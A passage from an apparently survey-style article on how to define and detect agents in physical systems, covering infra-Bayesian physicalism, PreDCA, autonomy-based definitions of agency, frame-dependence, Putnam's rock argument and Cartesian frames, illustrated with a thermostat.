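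A *weak simulation embedding* removes this limit by allowing a detour after each step:

$$(p,q) \in R \ \text{ and } \ p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \to \cdots \to q'' \ \text{ for some } q'' \text{ with } (p',q'') \in R.$$

The rest of the world can change during the detour. The definition also requires only that some path leads to the right state, so other paths may lead elsewhere. For example, $M$ might read a 1, move right, and then enter a state from which it never writes the copy. The weak version can therefore represent an agent that is interrupted or damaged partway through a calculation.

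However, the weak version also counts some worlds that don't run the agent in any ordinary sense. It puts no limit on what $M$ does to the tape during a detour, so $M$ could write the copy in the wrong cell. It also requires only that paths exist in the diagram of $M$'s states, not that $M$ ever follows them. If some path leads from each state of $M$ to every other, then $M$ contains $A$ as long as, for each working state of $A$, there is one state somewhere in $M$'s diagram that reads, writes and moves in the same way. $M$ could therefore "contain" the copying machine without ever copying a bit.

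An algorithm can check for either kind of embedding. It lists every pair of states, then repeatedly deletes pairs that break the rule until none of the remaining pairs do. But both definitions depend on how the agent's program is written. A machine that made an unnecessary move before copying the bit would do the same job as $A$, and a world might contain that machine without containing $A$.

An *embedding up to equivalence* requires only that $M$ weakly contain some machine that computes the same function as $A$. No general method can carry out the search for such a machine, because there are infinitely many candidates and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether even a single candidate computes the same function as $A$.

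An agent under these definitions isn't tied to a fixed set of locations, unlike the embedded automaton of Lewandowski and colleagues. But the observer has to know the agent's program before looking for the agent.

### Results of computations as part of the world

An agent can know its own program, so it could use such a search to locate itself. Kosoy and Appel propose that the world runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. This test doesn't compare the internal steps of programs.

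*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later introduction to the theory, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If someone types it into a working calculator, the digits on the screen depend on the answer. If nobody ever worked it out, and no 63 objects ever stood in a seven-by-nine grid, nothing physical would depend on the answer.

Applying the test requires considering mathematically impossible answers, such as 62. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe both a physical state $x$, which is a whole history of the universe, and a *computational universe* $y$, which lists an output for every program under consideration. Most such lists contain mistakes. Programs that never halt also get an output, which is harmless because no event could contradict it.

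A hypothesis is a joint belief about $x$ and $y$. It might include the belief that the number on a screen is the output of a certain program. An agent starts with many hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. Only some of them link programs to physical events, and the agent learns from experience which links hold.

This belief is a set of probability distributions, none of which counts as more likely than any other, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across the set. Kosoy had developed this approach, *infra-Bayesianism*, for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. For example, an agent might see one bit a day, where the bits on even days follow a simple rule and the bits on odd days follow no rule that the agent can represent. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the odd-day bits, and Kosoy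 points out that its errors there can prevent it from learning the even-day rule. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd-day probabilities unspecified and still learn the even-day rule.

The *bridge transform* determines which programs the world runs under a given hypothesis. It adds to each pair $(y, x)$ a set $\alpha$ of all the computational universes consistent with the physical facts. The true list $y$ must be in $\alpha$. A program is running if all the lists in $\alpha$ give the same output for it.

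A belief about $y$, $\alpha$ and $x$ is allowed if it survives the following test for every function $s$ that turns one list of outputs into another:

1. Replace $y$ with $s(y)$ in every case.
2. Discard the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$.
3. Ignore $\alpha$, and check that the resulting probabilities for $y$ and $x$ belong to the original hypothesis.

In other words, the hypothesis must still permit the result of any change to the programs' outputs that agrees with the physical facts. After the second step, the probabilities can add up to less than 1, so the sets include such incomplete distributions.

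### One program and one bit

The smallest example has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a physical world of one bit. The hypothesis gives the probability of each value of the bit given the program's output, but it gives no probability for the output itself.

| Physical bit | Chance of a 1 if the program outputs 0 | Chance of a 1 if the program outputs 1 | Probability that the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
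| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies it with errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | At least 0.8 |
| Is a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least 0 |

The figures in the last column are the *total variation distance* between the two distributions for the bit,

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_x \big|\,P(x \mid \text{output } 0) - P(x \mid \text{output } 1)\,\big|.$$

In the second row, the world behaves as though it copied the output 80% of the time and tossed a fair coin otherwise. The coin toss doesn't depend on the program, so the program may be idle in up to 20% of cases.

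The same calculation fails if the agent assigns an ordinary probability to the program's output. Suppose it believes that the output is 0 with probability 1/2 and that the bit is an independent coin toss. The belief that the program is idle then fails the test. The test allows an idle program's output to be switched to 0 in every case, which raises the probability of 0 to 1, but the hypothesis permits only 1/2. The belief that the program is idle in only some cases also fails, because switching the outputs in those cases to 0 or to 1 makes one of the two outputs too probable. Any belief whose probabilities add up to 1 must therefore treat the program as always running, although nothing physical depends on it.

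A hypothesis that assigns no definite probability to the output avoids this problem. Its set of distributions includes one for every possible probability that the output is 0, including certainty, so switching the outputs gives a distribution that is also in the set.

The problem also arises when the agent is certain of an output. If a hypothesis excludes every list in which 2 + 2 is not 4, no other answer can be in $\alpha$, and the world counts as running 2 + 2 whatever happens in it. An engineer who is certain that the thermostat's program answers "on" to "cold" would have to count that program as running even in an empty field. To look for a thermostat, the engineer needs a hypothesis that allows the program to give other answers.

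Kosoy and Appel recognise that this makes it doubtful whether there is an objective fact about which programs run. As a possible solution, they suggest that if a physical agent has learned that 2 + 2 is 4, its memory is part of the world, so the world now contains that fact, and other observers who know about the agent should agree. They have not turned this into a theorem.

### Seeing a red room

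An agent's program $G$ takes a history of past actions and observations and returns an action. Kosoy explained to Filan how such an agent would work out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers the history that ends with a red room, and supposes first that $G$ responds by raising the left hand, then the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs $G$ on that history, so the agent sees a red room.

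An observation is therefore part of an input on which the world runs $G$, and an action is the output that $G$ returns. The agent needs no separate bridge to identify which object is its camera. A towel over the camera is no longer a problem either, because a hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes dark must describe the camera in physical terms. The agent can also consider where it came from, since a hypothesis may imply that $G$ never runs. Its choices would make no difference in such a world, so it can plan for the worlds in which it exists.

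In the thermostat example, suppose $G$ answers "on" or "off" to each reading, and answers "off" to "warm". In a draughty house, the room sometimes turns cold, and its temperature a minute later depends on what $G$ answers to "cold". The world therefore runs $G$ on "cold", and the thermostat observes a cold room. In a house without draughts, a room that starts warm stays warm. Nothing depends on what $G$ answers to "cold", so there is no reason to believe the thermostat ever observes a cold room.

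This approach removes one of the choices that earlier methods left to the observer, between the strip alone and the strip with the heater, because both run the same program apart from the names of the outputs. But the approach doesn't single out the thermostat. The world also runs a program that takes the state of the heater and the draught and returns the next state of the room, because that program makes a physical difference too.

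Kosoy and Appel checked their definitions against ordinary models by translating a Cartesian environment into their terms. They proved that the translated world runs $G$ on exactly the histories that occur, and that every policy gets the same score as before. The result doesn't cover environments that simulate the agent in situations it never meets. A selfish physicalist agent would care about those simulations, because they run its program.

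For a physicalist agent, the world either runs $G$ on a given history or doesn't, and the theory does not represent how many copies of the agent there are. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine two servers that run the same AI in different rooms, then in the same room, and finally a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one.

To compare policies, the agent keeps only the members of its set in which $G$'s outputs match the policy. Kosoy and Appel require this match only for histories whose earlier stages the world has also run, so if someone starts a copy of $G$ with false memories, the agent isn't responsible for what that copy does. Without this restriction, the agent couldn't trust its memory enough to learn from it. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative.

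Kosoy and Appel still treat the sets of possible actions and observations as primitives, fixing both at the start, but they replace the link between those symbols and physical events. They also start with a known program $G$, so an observer looking for unknown agents needs a way to choose among all the programs that the world runs.

### Goals about computations

A physicalist agent's utility is a function of $y$ and $\alpha$, so it depends on which programs run and what they output. This function isn't defined in terms of particles or fields, and it keeps its meaning when the agent replaces one theory of physics with another, whereas De Blanc's agent had to translate its goal each time. Two physicalist agents with different bodies can also have the same utility function, since both assign utility to programs and their outputs.

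An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which diamonds can be defined. It then wants the world to run programs that compute how that physics unfolds when there are many diamonds. Kosoy accepts that such an agent would value a detailed simulation of a diamond as much as a real one. The agent also couldn't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one if both run the same programs.

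The theory places a much less welcome limit on what an agent can want. In the table for one program and one bit, the program may be running even when the bit is a fair coin toss. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because any description of the world might leave out finer details. Physicists might find structures smaller than any now known, and those structures might run programs nobody had considered.

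Because the agent prepares for the worst case, this affects its goals. If it would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is that the program runs anyway, and no action can rule that out. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never lowers an agent's utility, which they call the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose an agent cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Its utility must then satisfy

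$$U(\text{neither}) \le U(\text{red}) \le U(\text{both}), \qquad U(\text{neither}) \le U(\text{green}) \le U(\text{both}).$$

The agent can prefer red to green, but it can't dislike either room so much that it would rather see neither. A selfish agent always ranks death as the worst outcome, while an unselfish one ranks the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst. Adding a separate world full of misery can never make an outcome worse for the unselfish agent.

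People don't have such preferences, since they can imagine lives and worlds they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel call this odd and suggest several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, in which case it could rank death above the worst outcome. The mathematics may be wrong, or people may have to accept the principle.

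They also argue that an AI with a monotonic version of a person's goals would usually do what that person wanted. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something worse, but they expect it to face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. The argument is informal, and they caution that they may have missed other failures.

### A version that can rule programs out

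*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by using a *conservative* bridge transform. This transform starts with the beliefs that the original transform allows, keeps only those in which as little as possible is running, and then adds back whatever is needed to pass the test of switching outputs. If the physical bit is a fair coin toss, the agent can now conclude that the program is not running. The agent can also have a utility function that falls when a certain program runs, so it can consistently want to prevent suffering.

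But the conservative transform loses *refinement*, a property the original guarantees. Refinement means that when an agent narrows down a hypothesis, it rules out possibilities without adding any.

The counterexample has one program with two possible outputs, 1 and 2, and a world with one possible physical state. When the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is definitely idle. Learning that the output is 1 narrows the hypothesis by ruling out the list with output 2. Then $\alpha$ contains only the list with output 1, so the program is definitely running. The agent had excluded this possibility before it learned the output, although the physical world is the same in both cases.

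Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. No one knows whether it does, because neither version of the theory has results about learning yet. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this lack of results the biggest remaining hole in the theory.

### Which running programs are agents

Kosoy's proposal *PreDCA* (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses the bridge transform to look for agents without being given their programs. It is a plan for an AI that would identify the people who came before it and pursue what they want. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would first find the programs that the world runs, then work out how well each program pursues each possible utility.

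Let $G^*$ be the policy that a program $G$ follows, and let $U(\pi)$ be the utility to expect if $G$ followed policy $\pi$ instead. Before looking at $G$, one chooses a probability distribution $\xi$ over policies. The program's intelligence relative to $U$ is

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G^*)\,\big].$$

If one policy in 1,024 would do at least as well as the program's own, its intelligence is 10 bits. A program counts as an agent to the extent that some simple utility gives it a high score. The probability that $G$ has utility $U$ is proportional to

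$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G^*)\,\big]} = 2^{\,g - K(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility. A longer description of the goal therefore has to earn its place by making the program look more competent.

The thermostat has four possible policies, since it can output "on" or "off" for each of two readings. Let $\xi$ make the policies equally likely, and let each policy's score be its long-run average utility per minute.

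| Utility | Policies at least as good as the thermostat's | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a warm room, minus 0.6 for using the heater | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| The negative of the utility above | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |
| 1 for following the existing rule, otherwise 0 | 1 of 4 | 2 bits |
| Always 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 bits |

The measure distinguishes a goal from its exact opposite, which the score of MacDermott and colleagues could not do. It does this by assuming that a program is more likely to be good than bad at achieving its goal. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said were necessary.

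However, the thermostat's best score is only 2 bits. The goal of warmth at low cost beats the zero utility only if its description is at most 2 bits longer, and in any ordinary programming language it would be much longer. The most probable conclusion is therefore that the thermostat has no goal, which seems reasonable for a device with only two responses.

More complicated programs raise the opposite problem. Suppose a program takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes 5,000 separate choices between two options. If $\xi$ treats all policies as equally likely, the program's intelligence relative to the utility "do exactly what this program does" is 5,000 bits. That utility takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so $g - K(U)$ is about 4,000. The program's real goal might take only 200 bits to describe, but if the program makes mistakes, its intelligence relative to that goal might be 3,000 bits.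 The difference is then 2,800, so the real goal scores lower than the utility that just restates the program's behavior. Applied to people, the method could conclude that each person's only goal is to behave exactly as they do.

Kosoy and Appel suggest making $\xi$ favour simple policies, which largely solves this. The policy of a 1,000-bit program then has a probability of at least about $2^{-1000}$, so the program's intelligence can't be much more than 1,000 bits relative to any utility. The utility "do exactly what this program does" takes about as many bits to describe as it adds in intelligence, so a real goal with a short description can score higher.

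But this choice also limits how strong the evidence for a real goal can be. If a program consists of a general planning method and a goal, the goal's advantage over the zero utility is at most about the length of the planning method. Orseau and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared agents with devices.

After finding the agents, the AI would look for its *precursors*. An agent $H$ is a precursor if $H$ could have followed some policy under which the AI's program would never have run. The obvious example is a programmer who could have decided not to build the AI. But the definition can fail for this programmer if a hypothesis makes it certain that they build the AI, because supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's decision open.

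The AI would then have to decide which precursors are human. Kosoy proposes using their measured intelligence and a rough model of the brain, but she has no concrete plan for building this classifier. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* also gives a reason to doubt that the method could recover what people really want. Human biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable method couldn't separate widely shared values from the quirks of a civilisation.

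A list of running programs is also not enough to apply the measure of intelligence. A program is a function from inputs to outputs, and an observer has to specify which inputs represent observations and which outputs represent actions before the measure has a policy to score. If an agent uses an external computer, the observer must also specify how the agent's actions give the computer commands and how the results get back to the agent.

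Nobody can calculate the probability of a utility exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The bridge transform is a finite calculation when there are finitely many programs and physical states, but 100 programs with two possible outputs each have $2^{100}$ possible lists of outputs, and $\alpha$ can be any set of such lists. Kosoy and Appel leave the computational complexity of the calculation as an open question, and they don't specify which distribution over hypotheses an agent should start with.

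Their 2021 work also contains no proof that a physicalist agent would learn to act well. Kosoy told Filan that some simple guarantees looked provable. For example, if an agent loses almost nothing by doing an experiment that reveals which world it is in, it should do about as well as an agent that knew from the start. In most worlds, though, an experiment can do permanent damage.

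## Whether agency can be detected without choosing a frame

Every method so far, including the search for running programs, leaves some choice to an observer. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that no better method will remove this choice, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a *frame*. A frame is a choice of a boundary, a set of variables for working out what causes what, a test of whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a test of which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation.

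They adapt the four conditions from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which was meant to define agency without relying on an observer's choices.

### Agents that draw their own boundaries

Barandiaran and colleagues state three conditions for agency and apply them to five cases. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), be an active source of its interaction with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate this activity by its own norms (*normativity*).

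| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is hard to state precisely. An agent can't simply be whatever supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a system that changes the terms of its interaction with its environment:

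$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions, $p$, during an interval $T$, which the environment typically doesn't do. The diver's muscles do this by taking the diver from solid ground into free fall.

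Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that an agent must define its own boundary. A clock is a single thing because people treat it as one. If the same were true of an agent, the observer who treated it as one thing would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together. In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interaction with its environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. Its norms are whatever it needs to keep going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still bases norms and goals on such self-maintaining systems.

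Barandiaran and colleagues describe an ideal that closely matches the detection problem. Given a model whose variables give no indication of what they represent, one should be able to use the definition to find the boundary and the norms, and to decide whether there is an agent, almost automatically. They acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet allow this, because the modeller often chooses which quantities to treat as a condition $p$ and which as ordinary variables.

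Whether a thermostat meets this definition depends on how the modeller describes it. It seems to fail if maintaining a process means keeping it from decaying, since a metal strip doesn't decay when someone takes it out of the room. But Barandiaran and colleagues allow "maintaining" a process to mean keeping it stable within some range of states. If the processes are the changes between warm and cold and between on and off, then the room, the strip and the heater form a network, because each stops changing without one of the others. If the model also includes a fuel tank, which the heater needs and drains, then turning the heater off when the room is warm makes the fuel last longer and so keeps the network going. The thermostat then counts as an agent if the modeller treats the heater's setting as a condition $p$, but not if the modeller treats that setting as an ordinary variable.

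Several agents may also exist in one place under this definition, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-maintaining networks to overlap. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can establish agency in groups and in human-machine systems. A person and a committee they belong to might then both qualify as agents.

### The argument that every verdict needs a frame

Abel and colleagues separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it, which gives them four conditions for agency. They drop the requirement that a system define its own boundary, and they argue that nobody can apply any of the four conditions without first choosing a frame.

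"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" illustrates the problem of drawing an agent's boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. The paper also cites Jiang's result that an agent's optimal policy can change with the boundary. To discuss the source of action, it contrasts a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball, and points out that the method of Kenton and colleagues gives an answer only relative to a choice of variables. It also notes that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, and that a rock could have the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock", so a further principle is needed to rule out such goals.

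Abel and colleagues begin their argument about adaptation with a remark by the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never does, so it is adaptive only if changes in output count. They cite an earlier theorem as showing that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one considers meaningful. Even a heater stuck on can count as adaptive if someone describes it as following the thermostat's rule in cold minutes and the opposite rule in warm ones, and treats each switch between the rules as an adaptation.

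Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they give no formal definition of a frame or proof that agency depends on one. They conclude that *any* measurement of agency depends on a frame, which is stronger than their supporting claims. Those claims are that *nearly all* agents have several plausible boundaries, that in *some* cases the choice of variables decides whether a system is the source of its actions, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame but not in another. Some systems might still be classified the same way in every reasonable frame. Since an agent must meet all four conditions, failing one of them in every such frame would be enough to rule a system out. The stuck heater would be a good candidate if one could exclude the description with two rules as unreasonable.

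Different verdicts also needn't conflict, because whether the strip is an agent and whether the whole building is one are separate questions. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply for boundaries and say their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone, but much the same reply works for variables and adaptation. The thermostat's output responds to the temperature, while its rule stays fixed. The thermostat by itself doesn't adapt when an electrician rewires its heater, but the thermostat together with its designers does. These statements are all true, and people who disagree about the thermostat may only be using "agent" for different facts.

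The argument about goals is harder to answer. Two goals that predict the same behaviour are rival descriptions of one system, and observation can't distinguish between them. Barandiaran and colleagues offer a possible answer, because a cell's need for sugar follows from its chemistry and not from a guess about what its behaviour is for. Abel and colleagues don't address norms of this kind, since their argument concerns goals that an observer infers from behaviour. But as with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's viability, someone must still say what counts as the cell continuing to exist.

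### The rock that implements every automaton

If an observer may use any frame, every object contains every agent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument of this type in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out and criticises his argument. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam's simplest examples have no inputs.

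Putnam considers an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let $s_1$ be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ the set for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. To show that the rock implements an automaton that alternates between states A and B, Putnam groups these sets:

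$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6.$$

The rock goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$, the same sequence as the automaton. We could match it to any other automaton without inputs by grouping the rock's states differently. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, a rock would have every mind that running an automaton without inputs could produce.

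Chalmers objects that an implementation must also get the *counterfactual* transitions right, those that would have happened in other circumstances. If the rock had received a little more sunlight at 12:01, it might never have entered $s_2$, and Putnam's grouping does not determine what would have followed. The grouping also covers only the states that the automaton reaches on one run.

For example, the strip and the heater together have two states and two possible inputs, which makes four transitions. Only three of these occur in normal use, because a cold minute always leads to a warm one. A device that implements the same automaton must also handle the fourth correctly, by staying in its cold state if a second cold minute arrives. A tape that plays back one evening's sequence of "on" and "off" would match everything the thermostat did that evening but fail this requirement.

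Chalmers finds a way to repair Putnam's argument so that it meets the objection. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the dial's other positions provide physical states to match the automaton's unused ones. Chalmers proves that any object with both parts implements every automaton without inputs, including its counterfactual transitions. He concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe a mind.

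Inputs make the requirement stricter, but a similar construction still works. An *input memory* is a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a video camera that keeps recording. A device with an input memory, a dial and the right outward behaviour implements every automaton that behaves that way. For example, a device that answers "0" to every number, once given an input memory and a dial, implements an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and then answers "0" either way. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but he sees no easy way to avoid it for automata whose states have no parts.

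He therefore turns to *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and its next value may depend on the present values of all the others. A false implementation must now respond correctly to every recombination of its components, which it can do only if each component records the previous values of all the components. With three components, the device triples in size at every step. After 100 steps it would have to be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size, which is impossible for a real rock.

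Chalmers leaves two problems open. The giant device would still count as an implementation if it could exist, though he thinks it shouldn't. The requirement of separate regions also seems too strict for ordinary computers that move data around in memory.

The conditions exclude almost every object for complicated automata, but far fewer for simple ones. A thin piece of slate that warms and cools with the room has all four of the metal strip's transitions and lacks only the strip's effect on the heater. Chalmers accepts that most objects implement several automata, so an observer can choose which one to describe, but whether the object fits that description is still objective. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow a single system to implement several *complex* automata at once. If so, even a demanding description might not be the only one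 that fits.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program. Chalmers had already granted that Putnam's construction reproduces a trace, so the dispute is about whether the transitions not used in that run matter. They may not matter for consciousness. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's doubt that blocking an idle connection in a brain could change what its owner is experiencing. The case for counting them is stronger for agency, because asking whether a thermostat responds to the temperature means asking what it would do at other temperatures.

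Chalmers's conditions restrict which machines an object can implement, but not what a machine's states represent. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, every deterministic machine is an optimal agent relative to some POMDP. This holds even with all of the machine's transitions fixed, including those it never makes, because the interpreter can choose which beliefs and goals to attribute to it.

### Penalising long descriptions

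Putnam's groupings look like cheating because they are long lists compiled after the event, and a preference for short descriptions could exclude them. Matching the rock's states to the strip's requires a list of which minutes were cold. The draughts add an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty per minute, so the shortest list needs about 40 bits for an hour and 960 for a day. The mapping for a real strip, such as "bent to the left means cold", stays the same length however long the record is.

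But length depends on the language, which in this theory means the choice of universal computer. Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, explains how much this matters. Let $P_U(x)$ be the probability, after a small adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1, that computer $U$ produces output beginning with $x$ when its program is a series of coin tosses. For any two universal computers $U$ and $V$, there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that

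$$c\,P_V(x) \le P_U(x) \le C\,P_V(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

The bound holds because each computer can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. But it does little to constrain a single prediction because, as Müller notes, one can give the next bit almost any probability by choosing the right computer. For example, suppose $U$ gives a string $x$ a probability of one in a million. A new computer could print $x$ followed by a 1 if the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise run the rest of the program on $U$. This computer is still universal, but after $x$, the probability that its next bit is 0 is at most one in a million. Müller adds that there is no principled way to pick the correct computer or to average over all of them.

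Suppose the mapping for the real strip takes 50 bits in one language, and switching to another language can change the length of any description by up to 300 bits. After a day, the rock's mapping takes 960 bits in the first language, so in the second it takes at least 660 and the strip's takes at most 350. The strip therefore has the simpler mapping in both languages. After an hour, the rock's mapping takes only 40 bits in the first language, and either mapping could be the shorter one in the second.

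A longer record therefore settles the choice between the strip and the rock, but it may not settle whether the strip has a goal. The evidence for a goal has a fixed limit, which was only 2 bits for the thermostat under Kosoy's measure. That is too little to outweigh the length of "warmth at low cost" in an ordinary language, but it could be enough in a language with a very short word for that goal. Watching the thermostat for another year wouldn't help us choose between the languages.

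### Verdicts that many frames share

A verdict can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but anyone can check its speed relative to the platform. Similarly, two observers who use the same boundary, variables and tests must reach the same verdict on the thermostat. In Müller's theory, one may choose any universal computer but must keep it as new data arrive. A similar rule for frames would stop observers from changing frames to preserve a conclusion they favour.

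Some frames may be better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could develop Dennett's intentional stance into a principle for choosing the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. They leave comparing such principles to later work.

Another approach is to look for judgments about agency that are the same in every frame. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time passes between two events, but they all agree that a cause comes before its effect. Physicists know this because they have exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Nobody has such rules for converting judgments about agency between frames, and the first step towards them would be a formal definition of a frame.

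Müller uses agreement between frames in his own theory by counting as predictions only what follows whichever universal computer is chosen. He compares this with Newton's theory, which fixes what will happen, and quantum theory, which fixes only the probabilities. Müller's theory fixes even less, because it allows an infinite set of probability distributions and treats none as the correct one.

One could similarly require a verdict on agency to hold in every language that changes the length of any description by at most $k$ bits. No such language can reverse a lead of more than $2k$ bits, because the longer description can shrink by at most $k$ and the shorter one can grow by at most $k$. With $k = 300$, the real strip's lead of 910 bits over the rock after one day exceeds the required 600. But someone has to choose $k$, and without any limit, some language will reverse any finite lead. Boundaries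 and tests of adaptation raise the same problem, since someone has to exclude frames such as the one that made the stuck heater adaptive. Looking for verdicts that hold across frames therefore still requires someone to choose which frames to include. This is still progress, because people who can't agree on the best frame may agree on which ones are unreasonable.

### Taking choice as given

Instead of trying to define every term, a theory can keep one primitive and derive the others from it. Scott Garrabrant took this approach in 2020 with *Cartesian frames*, in which the primitive is choice. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of possibilities for the environment, a set $W$ of possible worlds, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair:

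$$\cdot\,: A \times E \to W.$$

The definition of a frame doesn't mention inputs, outputs or time. If the sets of options and possibilities are finite, the frame is a table with a row for each option and a column for each possibility. For example, the table for a heating controller with only two options has two rows.

| Option | Room is cold | Room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | on, cold | on, warm |
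| Always off | off, cold | off, warm |

Garrabrant defines observation by what an agent can make its choice depend on. An agent can observe an event if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it has an option that gives the same world as $a_0$ when the event holds and the same world as $a_1$ when it doesn't. The controller above can't observe whether the room is cold. If $a_0$ is "always on" and $a_1$ is "always off", the controller would need the option "on if cold, off if warm", and the table has no such row. A controller with a working sensor has two more options, this one and its reverse, so it can observe whether the room is cold.

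| Option | Room is cold | Room is warm |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | on, cold | on, warm |
| Always off | off, cold | off, warm |
| On if cold, off if warm | on, cold | off, warm |
| Off if cold, on if warm | off, cold | on, warm |

Now every pair of options has the combination it needs, so the controller can observe whether the room is cold. The definition requires a combination for every pair, so without the last row the controller couldn't observe the cold, because it could no longer combine "always off" for a cold room with "always on" for a warm one.

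Actions also become derived. An agent *controls* an event if one of its options guarantees the event and another guarantees that it doesn't happen. In both tables, the controller controls whether the heater is on. It controls both the voltage in a wire and the glow of the heater, so we don't need to decide which is its real action.

Garrabrant proves that no agent can both control and observe the same event, as long as the environment has at least one possibility. Suppose an agent controls an event. Then for any possibility for the environment, some option $a_0$ leads to a world without the event and another option $a_1$ leads to a world with it. To observe the event, the agent would also need an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ if the event happens and the same result as $a_1$ if it doesn't. But $a_0$ leads to a world without the event and $a_1$ to a world with it, so no such option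 exists. An agent's choice therefore can't affect the events it observes, which suggests an order in time even though the frame doesn't include time.

The theory can't be used to find agents from a description of physical dynamics alone, because someone has to supply the rows, which are the agent's options. A real thermostat follows one rule, so a table based only on what it does has a single row, "on if cold, off if warm". With one option, the thermostat always meets the condition for observing an event, because the option it needs is the one it has. It therefore counts as observing every event in the world, including the weather on other continents, and as controlling nothing. Exchanging the rows and columns also turns the environment into an agent, as in the model of Abel, Bowling and colleagues.

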